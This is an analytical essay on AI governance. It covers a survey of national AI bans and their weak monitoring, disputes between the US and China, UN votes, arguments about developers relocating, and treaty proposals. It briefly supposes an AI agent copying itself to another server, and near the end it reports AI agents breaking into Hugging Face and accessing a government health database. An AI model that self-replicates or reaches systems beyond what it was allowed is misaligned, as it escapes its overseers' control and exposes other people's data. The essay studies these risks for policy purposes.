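Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms everywhere. They accepted only original texts as evidence. A text counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such systems. They found 101 qualifying laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 relevant provisions. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

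Of the 382 provisions, 127 are bans: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with about a fifth of the capability bans. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India wrote 19 of the 24 capability bans, mostly in texts without legal force. None of the 127 bans sets a capability threshold, so a developer cannot tell from the wording how capable a model must be before it breaks the ban.

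Governments forbid different things even when they fear the same risk. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

| Source | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ethics texts in the United Arab Emirates | AI must not hurt or deceive people autonomously |
| Assessment framework for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia | Limits on self-replication, and a switch that stops the system in real time |
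| India's AI governance guidelines | A human must approve critical actions |
| The EU's Code of Practice | The developer must not go ahead unless its own assessment finds the risk acceptable |

Suppose an agent copies itself to another server after a manager approves. That would satisfy the Indian wording but might break the limit in New South Wales. The Emirati texts would not apply unless the agent hurt or deceived somebody, and in the EU the answer would depend on the developer's earlier conclusions about the risk.

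Governments that use numerical thresholds to impose duties set them at different levels. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a criterion for the severity of its risks. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have extra safety duties in the EU but fall outside the Korean category.

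Few binding bans cover the AI capabilities that could do the most harm. The survey found only one prohibition on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking or on letting AI control critical infrastructure. Most binding bans concern manipulation, children's safety or surveillance, where legislators could build on older laws. The survey somewhat overstates the gap because it leaves out national security law and statutes that do not address AI. In many countries, for example, using AI to make a biological weapon is a crime under laws that never mention AI, though those laws may not apply to the developer of the model used.

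### Why strict bans often have weak monitoring

Thirty-nine of the prohibitions are absolute, and 27 of these specify no way to detect a breach. Conditional bans are more likely to specify one. Absolute bans usually come from criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or the fear of a bad reputation. Conditional bans more often come from administrative systems that already have a supervisor, such as the EU's product safety rules.

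A criminal law can work without naming anyone to monitor compliance when victims can report the crime. The owner usually notices a theft, and the victim of a sexual deepfake can go to the police. But a model that could help design a pathogen has no victim while it stays on a company's servers, and outsiders may not know what it can do. The lack of a monitor therefore matters most for absolute bans on capabilities.

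Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not specify how anyone would notice a breach. Most of the others leave companies to monitor themselves or name no particular body. Only about eight name an independent monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or the official who runs an election in Singapore. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar body, but none has assigned it to watch for breaches.

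Schwab and colleagues recorded what the texts require but not whether anyone enforces them, and the two can differ a good deal. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Much of the pressure comes from government purchasing. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Britain has 12 binding provisions, but none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

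The researchers chose the jurisdictions rather than sampling them at random, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. They relied partly on AI translation for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers those categories most fully.

### The United States and China

The two countries outside the survey matter most for a capability ban, and their governments disagree about who should set limits. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He had taken the same position in India that February, as Telegraph India's *We reject global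 AI governance* reported. In New York he did urge other countries to pass their own laws, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, but he saw no reason to pause development.

The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a law such as California's SB 53 binds developers unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. American companies may therefore face their strictest legal limits from a state or from Europe, over the federal government's objections.

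China has asked for more international control of AI. At the Security Council its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on the technology and accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve a technological monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to oversight within the UN. In July 2025 China became the first major power to propose a world organisation for AI, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

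China's binding domestic rules are more specific than most in the survey. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard also sets numerical thresholds, which the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes lacks. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer.

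The Chinese measures show that a government can set numerical standards for a model's behaviour. However, they mainly control what the public sees. They do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, where a dangerous ability would first appear. China's support for UN oversight is weak evidence that it would accept a ban on capabilities, because no UN body has the power to inspect its laboratories.

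When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments did agree to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to discuss the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which schedule the next round of talks by the end of November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

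Neither the US nor China has explained what counts as an incident, how their AI hotline will work or which agency will use it, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng xử lý 'các sự cố AI'*. If both sides agreed to report any AI agent that breaks into the other's computers, they would also have a shared description of conduct that they might later forbid. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of this kind, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

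### What has the United Nations agreed to?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council also held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Dario Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which he described as a narrow agreement that all countries could support. He also called for systems to evaluate models and verify commitments.

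Governments have agreed more easily on studying AI than on what the UN should do about it. A UN General Assembly committee backed voluntary cooperation on military AI in November 2024 (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue by consensus (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members six months later, the United States voted no and called the panel an overreach (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

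| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, committee | Voluntary cooperation on military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| August 2025, Assembly | Creating the panel and the dialogue | Consensus | None | None | None |
| February 2026, Assembly | Appointing the panel | 117 | 2 | 2 | United States, Paraguay |
| November 2026, committee | The UN's role in non-military AI | 79 | 57 | 47 | United States, Britain, Japan and others |

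The last vote, on a Russian draft, was the most divided. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) takes its figures from the UN's press release. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, including Nakanune.ru in *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). That article lists China, India and Brazil among the supporters. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing AI for development, and CNews reports that it opposes letting a few companies and states monopolize the technology.

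This vote, 79 to 57, is a poor measure of support for AI limits because some countries opposed the draft for other reasons. The EU, which has the largest body of binding AI bans in the survey, objected because the draft tried to influence another UN process before talks there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The sponsor may also have mattered, since Belarus and North Korea were co-authors.

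Governments will almost certainly miss the target of agreeing on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The General Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December, but the draft does not ban any AI capability, and the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states. With less than four weeks left, there is hardly time to negotiate "clear and verifiable" limits, let alone a way to enforce them.

Countries have also struggled to agree on military AI. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The declaration was not binding, but the United States and China both declined to sign it, according to Asia Financial. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a more modest document at an earlier summit.

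An adviser on the declaration said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The fall from about 60 signatures to 35 is therefore some evidence that precise wording reduces support, even when a text has no legal force. But delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which would have made any joint text harder to sign.

### Does a national ban push development abroad?

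Opponents of a national ban on an AI capability often argue that somebody else will build the system anyway. The argument has four premises:

1. The ban stops work that companies in the country would otherwise do.
2. Those companies, or foreign competitors, can do the same work elsewhere.
3. At least one capable country will keep allowing it.
4. The finished system will endanger the country with the ban as much as one built at home.

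If all four are true, the country loses an industry, along with its influence over how that industry behaves, and is no safer.

Many existing bans would not lead companies to relocate. Hardly any company would move its laboratory because the EU outlawed social scoring. A ban on AI that automates research could more plausibly cause such moves, because leading developers badly want that capability.

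The second depends on what a company has to move. Training an advanced model takes a large data centre with thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and building one abroad can take years. But if the law at home covers only training on its own territory, a company can rent chips in another country over the internet without moving its staff. Companies that hope to edit embryos could relocate more easily, because a clinic is much smaller than a data centre.

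The third premise is credible for Europe because a developer that left could move to the United States, whose government opposes international limits. If the United States itself imposed a ban, the main alternative would be China, which supports limits in principle but has not accepted any on capability.

Because of the fourth premise, the relocation argument is much stronger against a ban on a capability than against a ban on a local use. A model that helps people make pathogens can endanger Europe from anywhere, particularly if its developer publishes the weights. But a ban on live face recognition protects people at a German railway station even if every company that makes the software is in Texas. This difference may be one reason governments without a leading developer have written so many more use bans than capability bans.

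### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Politicians often worry more about rival countries overtaking their own than about companies moving. President Trump said in September that calls to slow down would weaken America's lead over China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI. In such a dilemma, all countries would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do.

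Whether AI fits this description depends partly on how dangerous a system is to the country that builds it. Suppose a country gains 10 units by building a powerful system first and loses 300 if there is a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is 3 units, so the country gains 7 on average by going ahead. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 15 units, and the country would be worse off on average building the system even if its rivals never did. The break-even chance is 10 ÷ 300, or about 3.3 percent.

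Above that point, two governments that agree about the risk have a reason to keep a ban, provided each can check that the other is keeping it. The disagreement over a treaty is therefore partly about probability. Trump has dismissed warnings that AI will take over as a hoax, which puts his estimate near zero. The reasoning is weaker for weapons, because most of their harm falls on someone else. A country that is confident of controlling its military AI has much the same incentive to stay out of a ban as the countries that left the landmine treaty.

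### Control over markets, chips and people

A government can remove much of the benefit of moving abroad by banning the sale of a system wherever it was built, as the EU's AI Act already does. Suppose a company sells €20 billion of AI services a year, €5 billion of it in a market that bans models with a certain ability. If adding the ability would raise sales elsewhere by 10 percent, or €1.5 billion, the company does better to omit it and stay in that market, but if the increase would be 50 percent, or €7.5 billion, it does better to add the ability and withdraw.

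Market access therefore gives regulators the least leverage over the most valuable abilities. It also gives them little leverage over a model that the developer never sells, such as one used only to speed up its own research. Regulators in a large market could ban all products from a company that built such a model anywhere, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade in listed chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. But regulators would have to discover the model first, and the company's home government might retaliate.

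Some governments can also apply pressure by restricting access to advanced chips, because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits, and most of the best AI chips are made in Taiwan. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it did so to stay ahead of a rival. A country that denies chips to others while developing AI freely itself is unlikely to persuade them to accept a ban. Governments that control no part of the supply chain cannot use this method.

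The American rules of 2022 also barred American citizens and residents from helping to produce advanced chips in China without a licence, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. A government could restrict AI researchers in the same way, so that they could not escape a ban at home by moving abroad. This would severely limit ordinary scientific work, and it would not affect researchers who have never lived in the country.

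An agreement is also easier in one respect because only two countries have companies building the most capable models, whereas nearly every country can lay a landmine. If both prohibited a capability, the third premise of the relocation argument would fail for some time. However, either country could effectively veto the agreement, and other countries could eventually catch up, especially if advanced models remain free to download.

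### One model, different paperwork

A company can often change what it offers customers in one country instead of obeying that country's law everywhere or leaving.

| National rule | What the company can change | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to document or disclose | Reports and risk assessments | The same everywhere |
| Use ban | Contracts and checks on local customers | The same everywhere |
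| Behavioural rule | Filters for local users | The same, with different settings |
| Capability ban | The model itself, or its availability | Different or unavailable |

Schwab and colleagues describe a debate about how far companies will take advantage of differences between countries' rules. Christoph (2026) compares AI rules with the EU's data protection law. Companies serving Europe had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and it then made little sense to keep a weaker version for everyone else. With AI, building the model is the expensive part, and a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full documentation and others only the minimum.

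Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model rather than to each product built on it. Making a separate model for each market would cost so much that companies that sign the Code will tend to follow it everywhere. The two arguments are compatible, since Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models if European law requires changes to the models themselves.

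Companies can vary filters by country much more easily than models. After the Grok scandal in January 2026, X said it would block users in places where it is illegal from making pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear. Someone elsewhere could still make such a picture of a woman who lives in a country that forbids it, and users in that country could disguise their location. A capability ban would be harder to confine to one country. If a developer had to leave certain biology out of a model's training to sell it in Europe, it would need to train a second version for everyone else or sell the safer one worldwide. A ban in a large market could change the product for everyone, but the developer might instead decide not to sell there.

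### Doubts about a treaty

A treaty could close the gaps between national laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that applies above a threshold of computing power. National AI safety institutes would oversee compulsory audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. A summary of the proposal, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, accepts that the treaty would need both the United States and China. The institutes would also need much more authority, since few can now act on what they find.

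*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets out provisions to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its drafters admit that they are not experts in international law, and they expect governments to divide the subject among several treaties. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, think the warnings from technology executives make international legal efforts urgent.

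Others doubt that a treaty is the right instrument or that it could work. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) leaves open whether to use international law, even if international governance would be desirable. *Treaty-Following AI* describes problems that could remain even if governments negotiate in good faith. Checking how a state uses its AI agents could be very intrusive, and poorer members would need assurance that richer ones will keep sharing the benefits of AI after the treaty takes effect.

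Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, objects more broadly that no international agreement can bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He argues that countries without a leading developer should focus on how people use AI. On the evidence of 2026, he is right about the current government. But a government's position can change, as it did on the UN panel within six months, and rules on use cannot stop a dangerous model from escaping its developer's control.

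Researchers at the British think tank Chatham House expect meaningful coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Two smaller incidents offer an early test of that view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The United States and China agreed on their communication channel within days of that disclosure, but they had already been discussing it, and neither proposed a ban. A worse incident might persuade them to go further, but it could also make each more determined to control the technology first.

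Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fix their own laws without waiting for a treaty. The governments behind the 27 absolute bans that include no way to detect a breach could each assign that task to an existing body, without consent from the United States or China.
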